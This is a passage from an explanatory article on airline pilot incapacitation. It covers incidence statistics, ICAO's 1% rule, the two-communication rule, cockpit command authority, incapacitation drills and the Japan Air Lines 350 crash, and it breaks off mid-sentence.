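# Detecting impaired crew members, and whether automation can step in without undermining command

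## What counts as an impaired crew member, and how common is it?

Crew incapacitation occurs when a crew member becomes unfit, while on duty, to do the job safely. A pilot may have a heart attack, fall asleep, or have stomach pain so bad that they stop watching the instruments. Airlines guard against it mainly by putting two pilots in the cockpit and training each to watch the other and take over. Train drivers and ships' watchkeepers often work alone, and their employers rely more on devices that sound an alarm when the operator stops responding. Some small aircraft now carry equipment that can choose an airport and land there after the pilot has collapsed. This raises questions of command, because someone must decide when a machine may act in a pilot's place and who can stop it.

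### Two pilots and an autopilot

An airliner has two pilots. The captain, or commander, is legally responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, and the first officer, or co-pilot, is second in command. Either can be the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, or the pilot monitoring, who checks the pilot flying's actions and handles other tasks such as the radio. Crews usually swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the captain may well be monitoring when something goes wrong. A minute after an Airbus A320 took off from Surabaya, Indonesia, in July 2022, the first officer, who was flying, saw the captain sitting rigid. The captain had died, according to *Pilot Incapacitation*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, and the aircraft landed more than 40 minutes later.

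For most of a flight, the autopilot follows a stored route, or a heading, speed and altitude that the pilots select, and an automatic system sets the thrust. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the pilots' job during this time as supervising the automation and obtaining clearances from air traffic control. The automation helps when a pilot collapses in cruise, because it keeps the aircraft flying. It also makes the collapse harder to notice, since an incapacitated pilot can look much like a healthy one who has nothing to do at that moment.

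### What incapacitation covers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, defines incapacitation broadly. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* (2012), includes any reduction in medical fitness that is "likely to jeopardize flight safety", which can range from distraction by pain to sudden death. ICAO adds an operational definition, "any physiological or psychological state or situation that adversely affects performance", because smoke or a laser beam can disable a healthy pilot, and because the other pilot often can't tell whether a lapse comes from a brief epileptic absence, a heart condition, drugs, tiredness or trouble at home. The effect on the flying may be the same in each case.

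Rutten and colleagues classify cases along two axes. The first runs from total to partial incapacitation. A totally incapacitated pilot can perform no tasks, while a partially incapacitated one, whom many writers call impaired, can still perform some. The second runs from obvious to subtle, depending on what a colleague can see. A few cases show that the two axes are independent.

A seizure usually causes total and obvious incapacitation. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004), in *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, describe a Boeing 737 first officer who screamed during an approach, pushed the right rudder pedal fully down and slumped over the control column. Although the emergency was immediately obvious, the aircraft sank to 1,000 feet above the ground in a turn before flight attendants pulled him clear. Total incapacitation can also be subtle. ICAO gives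 the example of a pilot who silently loses consciousness during an approach but stays upright, so the other pilot notices only when an expected action does not happen.

DeJohn and colleagues describe a case of partial and subtle impairment in which the captain of an Airbus A300 was having a stroke. He flew the approach too fast and did not call for the landing gear, and when the first officer questioned him he only nodded. After landing, he applied take-off power on the taxiway. The first officer pulled the power back, the captain applied it again, and the first officer shut the engines down. A pilot in this state may be unaware of the problem or unable to judge it. Partial and obvious cases are the easiest to manage, because a pilot doubled up with stomach cramps generally says so and hands over.

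How obvious an impairment is depends on whether someone is there to see it. According to SKYbrary, the first officer of an Airbus A321 had a seizure in February 2024 almost immediately after the captain left the cockpit for a short break. The captain could not get back in at first and learned of the seizure only on returning.

A stroke or a faint may come without warning, whereas nausea and chest pain often build up gradually and leave time to tell a colleague. Rutten and colleagues point out that a single case can start as partial and end as total.

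ICAO also describes cognitive incapacitation, in which a pilot is disoriented or obstinate "while physically able and vocally responsive". It considers the captain the hardest case, and notes that such behaviour tends to recur over many flights and is sometimes caused by a physical illness, such as a brain tumour.

### Fatigue and deliberate harm

Fatigue fits ICAO's operational definition, and Rutten and colleagues count a pilot who has fallen asleep as fully incapacitated. Regulators nevertheless handle it separately from illness, through limits on duty hours. Unlike illness, fatigue can easily affect both members of a two-person crew at once, since they share the same schedule and the same night. In January 2024 an Airbus A320 captain was taking a planned sleep in cruise when the first officer also fell asleep. According to SKYbrary's summary, the aircraft flew more than 200 nautical miles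 and was out of contact with controllers for almost half an hour before the captain woke.

Deliberate harm is the act of a capable crew member who intends to damage the vehicle or the people in it. Medical writers sometimes class it as incapacitation, since a mental illness may lie behind the intent. Rutten and colleagues list suicide among the mental causes and count the 2015 Germanwings accident as incapacitation-related. But deliberate harm is a different problem for the rest of the crew. They detect incapacitation by noticing lost ability, such as a missed call or a slow correction, and a pilot who means harm has lost none. That pilot can answer questions properly, follow procedures and wait for a better moment. Concealment can begin long before the flight. Rutten and colleagues estimate that medical examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them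 for fear of losing their licences. Most of these pilots intend no harm, which is one reason why a concealed diagnosis is a poor indicator of intent to harm.

### Counting the cases

The best-known figures come from DeJohn and colleagues, who worked for the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and American Airlines. They collected medical events on US airline flights from 1993 to 1998, using a reporting form, the FAA's daily bulletins, accident databases and the press. Their definition of incapacitation was narrower than ICAO's. They counted pilots as incapacitated only if they could not perform any flight duty, and as impaired if they could still do something useful, such as read checklists. They found 39 incapacitations and 11 impairments on 47 flights in 85.7 million flight hours, or 0.45 incapacitations and 0.13 impairments per million hours.

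Rutten and colleagues cite the study's rate as 0.45 events per million flight hours in the body of their report, but as 0.45 per ten million in the conclusion. The original study gives 0.045 per 100,000 hours, which is 0.45 per million, so their conclusion understates the rate tenfold.

The denominator is also easy to misread. DeJohn and colleagues label their hours "revenue passengers hours", while Aviation Week's *FAA Tracking* describes them as airplane hours. They must be airplane hours, because the study counts 54.3 million flights, which works out to about 1.6 hours per flight. An airliner carries at least two pilots, so the rate for an individual pilot is about half the published one, near 0.23 per million hours.

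Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, looked for every incapacitation in 2004, on duty or off, among all 16,145 holders of a British professional pilot's licence and medical certificate. An event counted if it made the person unable to act as flight crew for at least ten minutes, or was of a kind that would have done so. They found 36 cases in notifications of illness and added four sudden deaths, for a rate of 0.25% a year. Including impairments raises the rate to 0.8%. Half of the 36 involved the heart or the blood vessels of the brain, and the others included collapsed lungs, panic attacks and epilepsy.

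An annual rate of 0.25%, spread over the year's 8,760 hours, is about 0.29 per million hours, close to the 0.23 in the American data. The agreement is encouraging, but it is partly luck because the two teams defined and gathered their cases so differently. The At Work Partnership (2014), summarising a systematic review, reports 0.19 to 0.46 in-flight incapacitations per million flight hours across four comparable studies.

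All of these are minimum figures. Evans and Radcliffe say theirs are low because the law required pilots to report only injuries and illnesses of 21 days or more, and doubtful cases were put in the milder category or left out. The records for impairment are much weaker. DeJohn and colleagues found nearly four incapacitations for every impairment, though they expected impairments to be at least as common, and they attributed this to reporting. A pilot's collapse leads to an ambulance and paperwork, but a pilot who flew badly for an hour with a virus would have to report himself, and few do. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* makes the same point about impairments that the second pilot quietly resolves, and pilots in a 2023 European survey recalled far more lapses than official records contain.

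Questionnaires capture the more common, milder cases. In a 1991 survey that DeJohn and colleagues review, 29% of 1,251 airline pilots said they had at some time been unwell enough in flight for another crew member to take over their duties. Stomach and bowel trouble accounted for 58% of these episodes and blocked ears for 14%. Only 3% of the episodes had definitely affected safety. The respondents were all still flying, so the survey missed anyone whose illness had ended their career.

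### Age

Risk rises with age in both datasets. Among the male pilots Evans and Radcliffe studied, the yearly rate was 0.11% for those in their twenties, 0.12% in their thirties, 0.23% in their forties, 0.42% in their fifties and 1.20% in their sixties. The last figure is based on seven cases among 581 men, too few to be confident that the true rate is above 1%.

Rutten and colleagues give estimates for sudden and complete incapacitation alone, built from the health of the general population. The lower estimate starts from deaths from cardiovascular disease and the upper one from hospital admissions, and both include a reduction because pilots are healthier than average. Converted into events per million hours, they are:

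| Age | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 45–54 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 55–64 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| 65–74 | 0.16 | 1.63 |

The columns differ by a factor of about 50 for the youngest pilots and ten for the oldest, so the table is better evidence for how risk changes with age than for the absolute risk. The method also misses incapacitations that heart disease statistics can't predict. In the year Evans and Radcliffe studied, two men in their twenties became incapacitated, one from a perforated appendix and one from epilepsy. Their rate, roughly 0.13 per million hours, is about twice the upper estimate for that age.

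Medical examinations remove some of this risk, but not enough to do without safeguards in flight. Every event in the British study happened to a pilot who had passed a recent examination. *Cardiac inflight incapacitations of U.S. airline pilots* (DeJohn, Mills and colleagues, 2018) compared pilots who had fallen ill in flight with others who had similar heart histories, and found that known heart conditions could not reliably predict who would be affected.

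### The 1% rule

No examination can eliminate the risk, so licensing authorities have to decide how much to accept. Many use the "1% rule": a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the predicted chance of incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. In *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, ICAO explains the reasoning behind this rule.

1. Several states aimed for no more than one fatal accident, from any cause, in 10 million flying hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).
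2. They allowed a tenth of that for human failure, and a tenth of the human share for medical incapacitation. Illness may therefore cause one fatal accident in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
3. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. A yearly risk of 1% is therefore about one in a million per hour (10⁻⁶).
4. Suppose that a flight lasts one hour, and that only the first and last three minutes are critical. If illness strikes at random, one incapacitation in ten falls in those six minutes.
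5. Suppose that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one out of every 100 of these critical cases.
6. Multiplying, 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹, which meets the target.

ICAO therefore credits the second pilot with cutting the risk of a fatal accident a thousandfold. Both the factor of 100 and the factor of ten depend on that pilot. The factor of ten comes from ignoring the other 54 minutes of the hour, but a lone pilot who dies in mid-cruise will also crash, only later. Ignoring those minutes is legitimate only if the second pilot always copes during them. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), FAA staff who reviewed the rule in *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, list this assumption among the rule's weakest.

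The 1 in 100 comes from a single set of simulator trials that P. J. Chapman, the medical director of a British airline, published in 1984. During routine checks, instructors had the pilot flying feign a subtle incapacitation at a critical moment, more than 1,300 times. In 800 of the exercises nothing else went wrong, and observers judged that two would have ended in a crash, or 1 in 400. The rule's designers used the more cautious 1 in 100 because the crews knew that an incapacitation was coming at some point, which crews on real flights do not. In the other 500 exercises the instructors added a major technical failure, and eight would have ended in a crash, about 1 in 62. ICAO leaves that result out of its calculation because the two events are so unlikely to coincide.

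An older experiment had much worse results. Harper, Kidera and Cullen simulated subtle incapacitations around 1971, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash, according to DeJohn and colleagues. Some of those crews protested that they would never have let it happen in a real aircraft. ICAO began requiring incapacitation training in the 1970s, between the two experiments, which may explain much of the difference.

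Accident records support the more optimistic figure. DeJohn and colleagues cite 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968. Five of those deaths led to accidents, four of them fatal, which killed 148 people. In their own study, covering 1993 to 1998, four pilots died and every aircraft landed safely. Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, found 98 cases of pilots incapacitated for medical or physiological reasons, most of them in airline operations. Ten ended in a fatal accident, all on flights with only one pilot.

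Greenhaw and Tvaryanas redid the calculation with current data, using an average flight of two hours and a critical share (the time below 1,500 feet) of 3% instead of 10%. If the colleague still fails to take over 1 time in 100, the accident rate is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about a third of the permitted one accident in a billion hours. At Chapman's raw failure rate of 1 in 400, a pilot could have a yearly incapacitation risk of 11.4% before reaching that limit. If the colleague fails a quarter of the time, as in the older experiment, a pilot with a 1% yearly risk would produce almost nine times the permitted rate. The result depends on how often a real colleague fails to take over in time, and the two FAA reviewers proposed repeating the simulator study to find out.

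The arithmetic also treats the risks to the two pilots as independent. That is reasonable for heart attacks, but in DeJohn and colleagues' data, each flight on which more than one person was affected had a shared cause: loss of cabin pressure, carbon dioxide from dry ice in the hold, or fatigue. The fatigue case ended in the crash of a DC-8 cargo aircraft, whose captain had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours and whose first officer for 47. The study's only other accident also came from an impairment, when a captain wearing contact lenses that corrected one eye for distance and the other for reading misjudged his height and hit the approach lights. None of the 39 incapacitations led to an accident. DeJohn and colleagues suggest that a fit colleague can see and deal with a dramatic collapse, whereas nobody in these two crews recognised how serious the problem was.

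The 1% rule was never meant for such cases. Evans (2009), then ICAO's head of aviation medicine, explains in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* that doctors developed it for heart disease in the early 1980s and later extended it to any illness that might strike suddenly. The FAA had not adopted it by 2023, and Canada accepts 2%, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a qualified safety co-pilot. ICAO says the 1% rule cannot apply to a commercial pilot flying alone. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that doctors would need a new method of assessing risk before airlines could leave one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other sleeps.

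## How do crew members notice that a colleague is failing?

A second pilot makes a flight safer only if they notice when the first is no longer fit to fly. In *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, ICAO calls the goal a "fail-safe crew", in which at least one fully competent pilot is always at the controls and crew members continuously watch each other's actions. A pilot who screams or slumps forward is easy to notice, but one who looks normal and has stopped taking things in is much harder to spot, and airlines have special procedures for that case.

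### Callouts and expected replies

*Pilot Medical Monitoring* (Reston, Vasquez and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA by the research organisation MITRE, describes how one pilot recognises that another is failing. The observer watches for actions that are late, missing, clumsy or plainly wrong, and listens for replies that are late, incoherent or beside the point. Both require knowing what the colleague should have done or said at that moment.

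Standard procedures help crew members notice that a colleague is failing. At fixed points in a flight, one pilot makes a callout, a short set phrase that requires a reply. In a descent, for instance, the pilot monitoring announces that the aircraft is nearing its assigned altitude, and the pilot flying acknowledges and levels off. Similarly, in a cross-check, one pilot changes a setting and the other confirms it aloud. Silence after a callout is a warning because a reply is required, whereas people often let a remark pass in ordinary conversation.

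ICAO considers the exchange of information between crew members as important a reason for standard procedures as good flying technique. This exchange matters most when the autopilot is flying the approach, because regular spoken exchanges may then be the only way to notice that a pilot has lost consciousness.

Briefings extend the same idea to a whole phase of flight. In *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (1990), Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, recommends a detailed briefing immediately before each take-off, approach and landing. Once the crew have agreed how they will fly the approach, the pilot monitoring can compare what happens with the plan instead of relying on a feeling that something is off.

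### The two-communication rule

According to ICAO, 81 simulated incapacitations showed that crews needed a way to detect a subtle incapacitation before it became dangerous, and an organised way to handle it once they had detected it. The two-communication rule met the first need. In *Order in the Cockpit*, Pope credits the rule to United Airlines and reports that most crews had adopted it by 1988.

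Under the rule, a pilot should strongly suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague does not respond appropriately to two verbal communications. A single communication is enough if it concerns a significant deviation from standard procedure or the normal flight path.

Suppose the captain is flying a descent to 10,000 feet. At 11,000 feet the first officer calls "one thousand to go" twice and gets no reply either time. The first officer should now suspect incapacitation, even though the aircraft is where it should be. If the aircraft instead sinks below 10,000 feet, the first officer has grounds for suspicion as soon as the captain fails to react to one warning.

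Real cases are less clear. ICAO quotes a pilot's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about a captain who twice descended through the assigned altitude, once by 400 feet and once by 500. The pilot made every callout and also told the captain that they were too low. The captain corrected the descent each time, but slowly. He also flew imprecise speeds and headings and missed several radio calls. The pilot said by telephone that the captain had reacted "almost catatonically", but that other aspects of the trip were reasonably normal.

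This captain responded, so whether the rule applied depends on how "appropriately" is interpreted. The same is true of the A300 captain who nodded at his first officer's question while having a stroke. A nod that leaves the speed uncorrected is a poor answer, but the other pilot has to judge that during an approach.

How the pilot words the question matters too. In one of Pope's invented scenarios, a captain in cruise turns 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet without explanation. The junior pilot asks, "Are you all right, sir?" The captain sneers "Of course!", and the junior pilot drops the matter. Pope then has the junior pilot ask whether the captain knows that he is off course and off his altitude. Almost anyone can answer the first question by reflex, but answering the second requires knowing where the aircraft is and where it should be, which an impaired pilot may not know.

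Pope argues that crews should ideally never need a second communication, because any fit pilot who understands the rule will answer the first. A captain who habitually ignores remarks weakens the rule, since colleagues get used to his silence.

### How long it takes

In a 1971 simulator study, Harper, Kidera and Cullen staged subtle or partial losses of function among airline pilots and measured how long the rest of the crew took to notice. Rutten and colleagues report that detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of 1.5 minutes. A quarter of the sessions ended in a crash.

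Whether an average detection time of 1.5 minutes is fast enough depends on the phase of flight. An airliner on a normal final approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it loses about 1,000 feet in that time and nearly 3,000 feet in the longest detection time, four minutes. The 1% rule treats the last three minutes of a flight as critical. If a pilot became incapacitated at the start of that period, an average detection would take half of it, and the slowest would come after the aircraft had reached the ground. In cruise, with the autopilot engaged, a four-minute delay would usually do no harm.

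These crews flew before ICAO required incapacitation training, and today's crews may well be faster.

Raboutet and Raboutet, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2005), a non-profit that publishes safety research, held that incapacitation causes an accident only if it is sudden and total and affects the pilot at the controls during a critical phase of flight. If so, being slow to notice a partial failure would rarely be fatal. The 1971 simulator crashes count against this view, as do the two accidents that followed unrecognised impairments in DeJohn and colleagues' records.

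### What pilots say they notice

To gather evidence from real flights, Rutten and colleagues surveyed European pilots online in November and December 2023, distributing the survey through airlines and pilot unions. The 31 questions covered incapacitation, fatigue and grogginess after sleep. The team kept 6,300 of the 6,645 complete responses after removing unrealistic or nonsensical ones. Just over half of the respondents were captains, and the average pilot had 19 years' experience and 9,306 flight hours.

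One question listed eight signs and asked which of them the pilot had ever used to judge whether a colleague was fit to fly.

| Sign | Pilots who chose it | Share of 6,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes | 3,369 | 53% |
| Yawning | 2,427 | 39% |
| No response | 2,060 | 33% |
| Inappropriate actions or reactions | 1,943 | 31% |
| Restlessness | 1,394 | 22% |
| Irrational professional behaviour | 1,042 | 17% |
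| Heavy sweating | 582 | 9% |
| Pallor | 543 | 9% |

The two signs pilots reported most often were both signs of sleepiness. On average, pilots had asked a colleague about fitness to fly 43 times in their careers because they suspected fatigue, and about nine times because they suspected illness. A third had relied on a lack of response, which is also the basis of the two-communication rule.

Colleagues also notice different symptoms than the affected person does. The survey asked about sleep inertia, the grogginess and slowed thinking that follow waking, and the team sorted a sample of the answers by symptom. Slow thinking made up 33% of the symptoms that pilots described in themselves but only 9% of those they saw in others. Abnormal or incoherent speech and responses made up 3% of the symptoms in themselves and 25% of those in others. These percentages are based on few reports, since only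 79 of the 340 sampled answers about a pilot's own sleep inertia mentioned any symptom. Still, the contrast suggests that spoken exchanges are useful because a groggy pilot may not notice what is wrong with his own replies.

Pilots reported identifying a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 flight hours and taking control because of one about once every 1,667 hours, so roughly three-quarters of the cases they recognised did not lead to a takeover. They reported taking control because of a total incapacitation about once every 10,000 hours.

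### Why the survey figures are so high

At the survey's rate of once per 10,000 hours, the average respondent would have taken over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in a career. At the rate in DeJohn and colleagues' records, only about one in 470 pilots with the same number of hours would ever have sat next to such a colleague. Several weaknesses in the survey help to explain this gap of more than 400-fold.

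Pilots estimated from memory how often something had happened over their whole career. Some said they had asked a colleague about fitness to fly 999 times. Rutten and colleagues interpret this number as meaning "very often", but they still included it in their averages.

A few extreme answers strongly affect the averages. One respondent's figures implied a takeover for total incapacitation every 30 flight hours, and the highest rate for subtle incapacitation was one every six hours. Each of these answers accounts for about 5% of the average for all 6,300 pilots. For total incapacitation, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, is seven times the mean. Rutten and colleagues don't give medians, which extreme answers barely affect. The median for total incapacitation may well be zero.

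The published rates also seem to be averages of each pilot's own rate, so a newcomer with one takeover in 200 hours counts as much as a veteran with 20,000 hours. This affects the results less than the outliers do. For questions to colleagues about illness, dividing the average count by the average hours gives one per 1,086 hours, compared with the published one per 909.

Self-selection probably also raised the numbers. Another 4,646 people started the survey but did not finish it, and pilots with an incident to describe had more reason to finish. The survey's introduction told respondents that the research was about flights with one pilot at the controls, which gave anyone worried about losing the second pilot a motive to recall how often one had been needed.

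The questionnaire's definitions were also loose. It did not define total incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues say it did not define subtle incapacitation either, but the copy in their appendix prints ICAO's description, which begins with a "reduced state of alertness". A tired colleague would qualify with or without that description. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific type of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% stomach illness. In many of the takeovers, one pilot may therefore have flown the aircraft while the other dozed or was in the toilet, which few people would report to an aviation authority.

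Official records, by contrast, undercount incapacitations. ICAO notes that not every state sends it reports, and that a colleague often files the report without naming the person who fell ill, which makes it hard to find out what happened. The true frequency probably lies between the two sources' figures, neither of which is a good estimate.

The survey is more useful for comparing two kinds of event, because exaggeration affects both to some extent. Takeovers for subtle incapacitation outnumbered those for total incapacitation by six to one, whereas in the American records incapacitations outnumber impairments by about 3.5 to one. This supports the suspicion that partial failures are common and mostly go unrecorded. But the survey can't show how many partial failures crews missed, since pilots can only report the ones they noticed.

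### When a junior pilot stays silent

Noticing a problem helps little if the pilot who notices it says nothing. Besco considers a slow decline in the captain the most difficult case. Captains constantly check their subordinates for poor work, but formal programmes to train subordinates to do the same for captains had begun only in the decade before he wrote. Nausea or unconsciousness is obvious to everyone, but the effects of lost sleep, emotional stress, medication or alcohol are not. A co-pilot has to notice the odd behaviour, describe it and judge how dangerous it is, while worrying that the captain may retaliate.

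Besco thought first officers would speak up only if the airline protected them. He quotes a rule that had been in American Airlines' procedures for more than 25 years. It made the first officer responsible for telling the captain immediately if he believed the aircraft was in jeopardy or someone was handling it improperly. The captain could disregard the advice, but the first officer had to keep offering it. The captain therefore had no authority to order him to be quiet, and the company could not punish him for speaking.

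Pope quotes a 1981 study of cockpit communication in which NASA researchers concluded that overbearing captains "severely inhibit information transfer" from subordinates, even when the situation may be dangerous. The researchers also found that crews who more often acknowledged each other's commands, questions and observations made fewer errors. Acknowledgements may prevent mistakes by confirming that a message has arrived, but the association is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a crew that is coping well also has more time to talk.

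People outside the cockpit may also have decisive evidence that a pilot is making a mistake, but that evidence doesn't always reach the pilots. In the United Kingdom in 1989, the pilots of a Boeing 737, neither of them incapacitated, shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft crashed. According to ICAO, cabin crew had seen flames coming from the other engine, but the pilots never heard about it.

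Most major airlines now teach crews to cooperate and speak up through crew resource management training, and many include cabin crew. ICAO believes the training helps but acknowledges that assessing it is controversial, because relationships between people are hard to measure. Smaller operators often provide less of this training and tolerate more individual ways of working.

### When the colleague denies the problem

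A pilot who speaks up may meet a confident denial from a colleague who is unaware of any problem. Pope gives an example in which a captain drifts off the approach path and ignores two warnings, so his colleague takes the controls. When the captain recovers, the last thing he remembers is that every instrument was correctly centred, and he has no memory of the warnings. To him, the other pilot has seized the aircraft for no reason. Some lapses last only seconds, so the impaired pilot may show no signs of a problem by the time the two argue about it.

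ICAO warns that colleagues may also attribute poor handling to lack of recent practice, and that mild impairment can go undetected throughout a normal flight. The same impairment may become dangerous in an emergency, which demands quick thinking and precise flying. ICAO regards training as highly effective against physical incapacitation but apparently less effective against mental incapacitation.

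Sometimes the evidence becomes convincing only over several flights. Another report to NASA described a captain who repeatedly strayed from his altitude on the first trip of a month and flew poorly for the rest of the month. He thought slowly and needed reminding even to sign the required papers. Only other crew members can see such a pattern, but a chief medical officer quoted by ICAO said that colleagues often covered up psychiatric disturbances. He added that eccentricity was hard to distinguish from illness, and that aviation attracts eccentrics.

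Nuclear power plants have a more formal way of collecting such observations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 fitness-for-duty rule required plants to train staff to recognise signs of drug or alcohol use, fatigue and other impairment in one another. Staff had to report concerns to a designated person. A worker reporting a colleague did not have to diagnose the problem or confront a superior alone, and the plant could take the colleague off duty while it investigated.

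An airline can relieve a captain whose flying has deteriorated over a month. During a flight, only the pilot who raised the concern can relieve the captain, and that pilot may have only minutes to decide.

### When the same cause affects both pilots

Besco describes an informal society of airline co-pilots, the Green Eagles, whose joking code of ethics included the advice "Don't sleep while the Captain is." The advice has a serious basis, because crew members must be alert to notice a colleague failing, and some causes of impairment disable them too. Rutten and colleagues think most known accidents involving incapacitation had such a cause, excluding those in which a pilot deliberately crashed the aircraft.

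On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed near Grammatiko, Greece, killing all 121 people on board, after hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) had disabled the pilots. Hypoxia dulls judgement before it causes unconsciousness, so two pilots breathing the same thin air lose the ability to recognise the problem in each other at about the same time as in themselves.

In January 2024, the first officer of a Batik Air A320 in Indonesia dozed off while the captain was asleep on a planned rest, leaving no one to notice. According to SKYbrary, controllers had already told the crew to join an arrival route 125 nautical miles away. By the time the captain woke and roused his colleague, the aircraft had flown well beyond that distance, and they had to ask controllers how to get back on course.

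Many airlines have their two pilots eat different meals at different times, so that one bad dish doesn't disable them both. There is no equally simple way to keep both from being tired at once.

When neither pilot is alert, the first outside sign is often that the crew stop answering the radio, and a controller finds it very hard to tell from the ground what has happened. If the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft will probably keep following its planned route. The authorities may send military aircraft to look into the cockpit, but according to SKYbrary, the controller can do little except keep other traffic clear.

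## How can a crew take control from one of its own members?

Each pilot's seat has its own flying controls, so an alert pilot can take over from an unconscious colleague without physical difficulty. Taking over is harder when the unfit pilot is awake and objects, and harder still when that pilot is the captain, whose orders the rest of the crew normally have to follow.

### Who is in command

ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) defines the commander as the pilot whom the airline has designated to be in command and charged with the safe conduct of the flight. The commander is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". Command is therefore separate from control of the aircraft, so a first officer who takes the controls has not yet taken command.

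The US airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) are more explicit about the crew. The commander is responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane, and has full authority "without limitation" over the other crew members and their duties. The airline's dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground, can cancel or redirect it if the dispatcher or the commander thinks it can't safely continue as planned. A dispatcher who learns that the commander is ill can send the aircraft to another airport, but someone on board still has to fly it there.

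The words "while in command" imply that command can end during a flight, but ICAO's chapter on the commander's authority gives no test for when it ends and doesn't specify who takes over. Airlines set these rules in their operations manuals. With two pilots, the first officer takes over, while long flights with extra pilots need a more detailed order of succession.

In April 2021 an All Nippon Airways Boeing 787 was carrying cargo from Paris to Tokyo with three pilots, two of them qualified captains. *重大インシデント報告書*, a serious-incident report from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), identifies only one of the two as the commander. The other, the relief captain, lost consciousness in the right-hand seat about 1,600 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The commander and the co-pilot, who had been resting, took over the flying and landed at Novosibirsk 2 hours and 37 minutes later. Because the relief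 captain was not the commander, they did not have to transfer command.

If the commander collapses, whoever takes over needs the commander's authority as well as the controls. ICAO allows the commander to depart from the rules of the air when safety makes it absolutely necessary, and a first officer who has to leave an assigned altitude at once may need that permission.

### The incapacitation drill

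In training, airline pilots practise a drill for responding when the other pilot collapses or fails the two-communication rule. The drill varies between airlines, but the order is broadly as follows.

1. The fit pilot takes the controls and, if necessary, returns the aircraft to a safe flight path.
2. He or she announces it aloud with a set phrase such as "I have control", so that a colleague who is still conscious knows to let go.
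3. The fit pilot engages the autopilot, if it is not already flying.
4. The fit pilot makes sure that the colleague cannot fall against the controls or move them.
5. The cabin crew come to the cockpit, hold the person clear of the controls and begin first aid.
6. The fit pilot declares an emergency, which gives the flight priority and brings medical help to the airport.
7. The fit pilot lands at a suitable airport.

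Flying comes before first aid because everyone on board depends on it. The remaining pilot engages the autopilot early because they now have two jobs and need time to talk to controllers and plan a landing. Keeping the impaired colleague clear of the controls can take several people. When the first officer of a Boeing 737 had a seizure with his foot on the rudder pedal, the captain needed flight attendants to pull him away.

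The last two steps can conflict with caring for the patient. After the captain collapsed on the flight from Surabaya in 2022, the crew made an urgency call and asked to return, and a medically qualified passenger found no signs of life. According to SKYbrary, the crew took more than 40 minutes to land because of attempts to resuscitate him.

A colleague who seems to recover may collapse again, so the drill continues after he wakes up. In December 2019 the first officer of a Cessna 208 on an Indonesian domestic flight briefly lost consciousness while talking about a family health problem. SKYbrary reports that the captain declared an emergency and diverted to Dili, and that the flight continued only after the first officer passed hospital checks. Investigators found no physical illness and concluded that emotional stress had made him hyperventilate.

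According to SKYbrary, the loss of one of two pilots is unlikely to be a significant risk, given how much attention it gets in training, especially for approaches in very poor visibility. That is reasonable when a pilot collapses, but the drill works best on someone who lies still or cooperates. Rutten and colleagues point out that a subtly incapacitated pilot may deny that anything is wrong. The pilots on the next three flights had to deal with someone who was conscious and could resist.

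### Japan Air Lines 350

On 9 February 1982 a Japan Air Lines DC-8 with 174 people on board was about to land at Tokyo's Haneda airport. It had a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems. According to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Japan Air Lines Flight 350*, which draws on the official report, the captain cried out during the final approach. At 164 feet he disconnected the autopilot, pushed the nose down and cut the engine power. The first officer pulled back on his control column while the flight engineer got up and tried to restrain the captain, but they could not fully stop the descent. The aircraft came down in shallow water short of the runway, and 24 people died.

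Both colleagues noticed and acted at once. An aircraft descending at a normal rate of about 700 feet a minute takes 14 seconds to cover 164 feet, and the dive left them less time than that. The captain's cries were an ambiguous warning. If the first officer had taken over because of them, he would have found it hard to prove afterwards that he had prevented a crash.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official report, *航空事故調査報告書* (1983), states that the sky was clear and visibility was 25 kilometres. The commission also recovered enough of the aircraft to rule out a fault in the airframe, engines or controls, so it did not have to rely on the two men's word.

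The commission also studied the crew's injuries, in a part of the report now published by the Japan Transport Safety Board. The flight engineer had face wounds and two broken upper arms, and said he had undone his seat belt just before the crash. By the commission's measurements, a man of his height who was belted in and facing forward could not have hit his face on the power levers or the main instrument panel. Newspapers had reported the struggle within a week of the crash, citing police and unnamed officials. *Struggle in DC8 cockpit before Tokyo crash*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, quotes a Japanese news agency's account that the engineer "stood up to seize the captain".

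The captain's employer already knew that he had been ill. He had been flying domestic routes as a co-pilot, and the airline restored him to command in November 1981, less than three months before the crash. The commission lists the steps that led to this decision:

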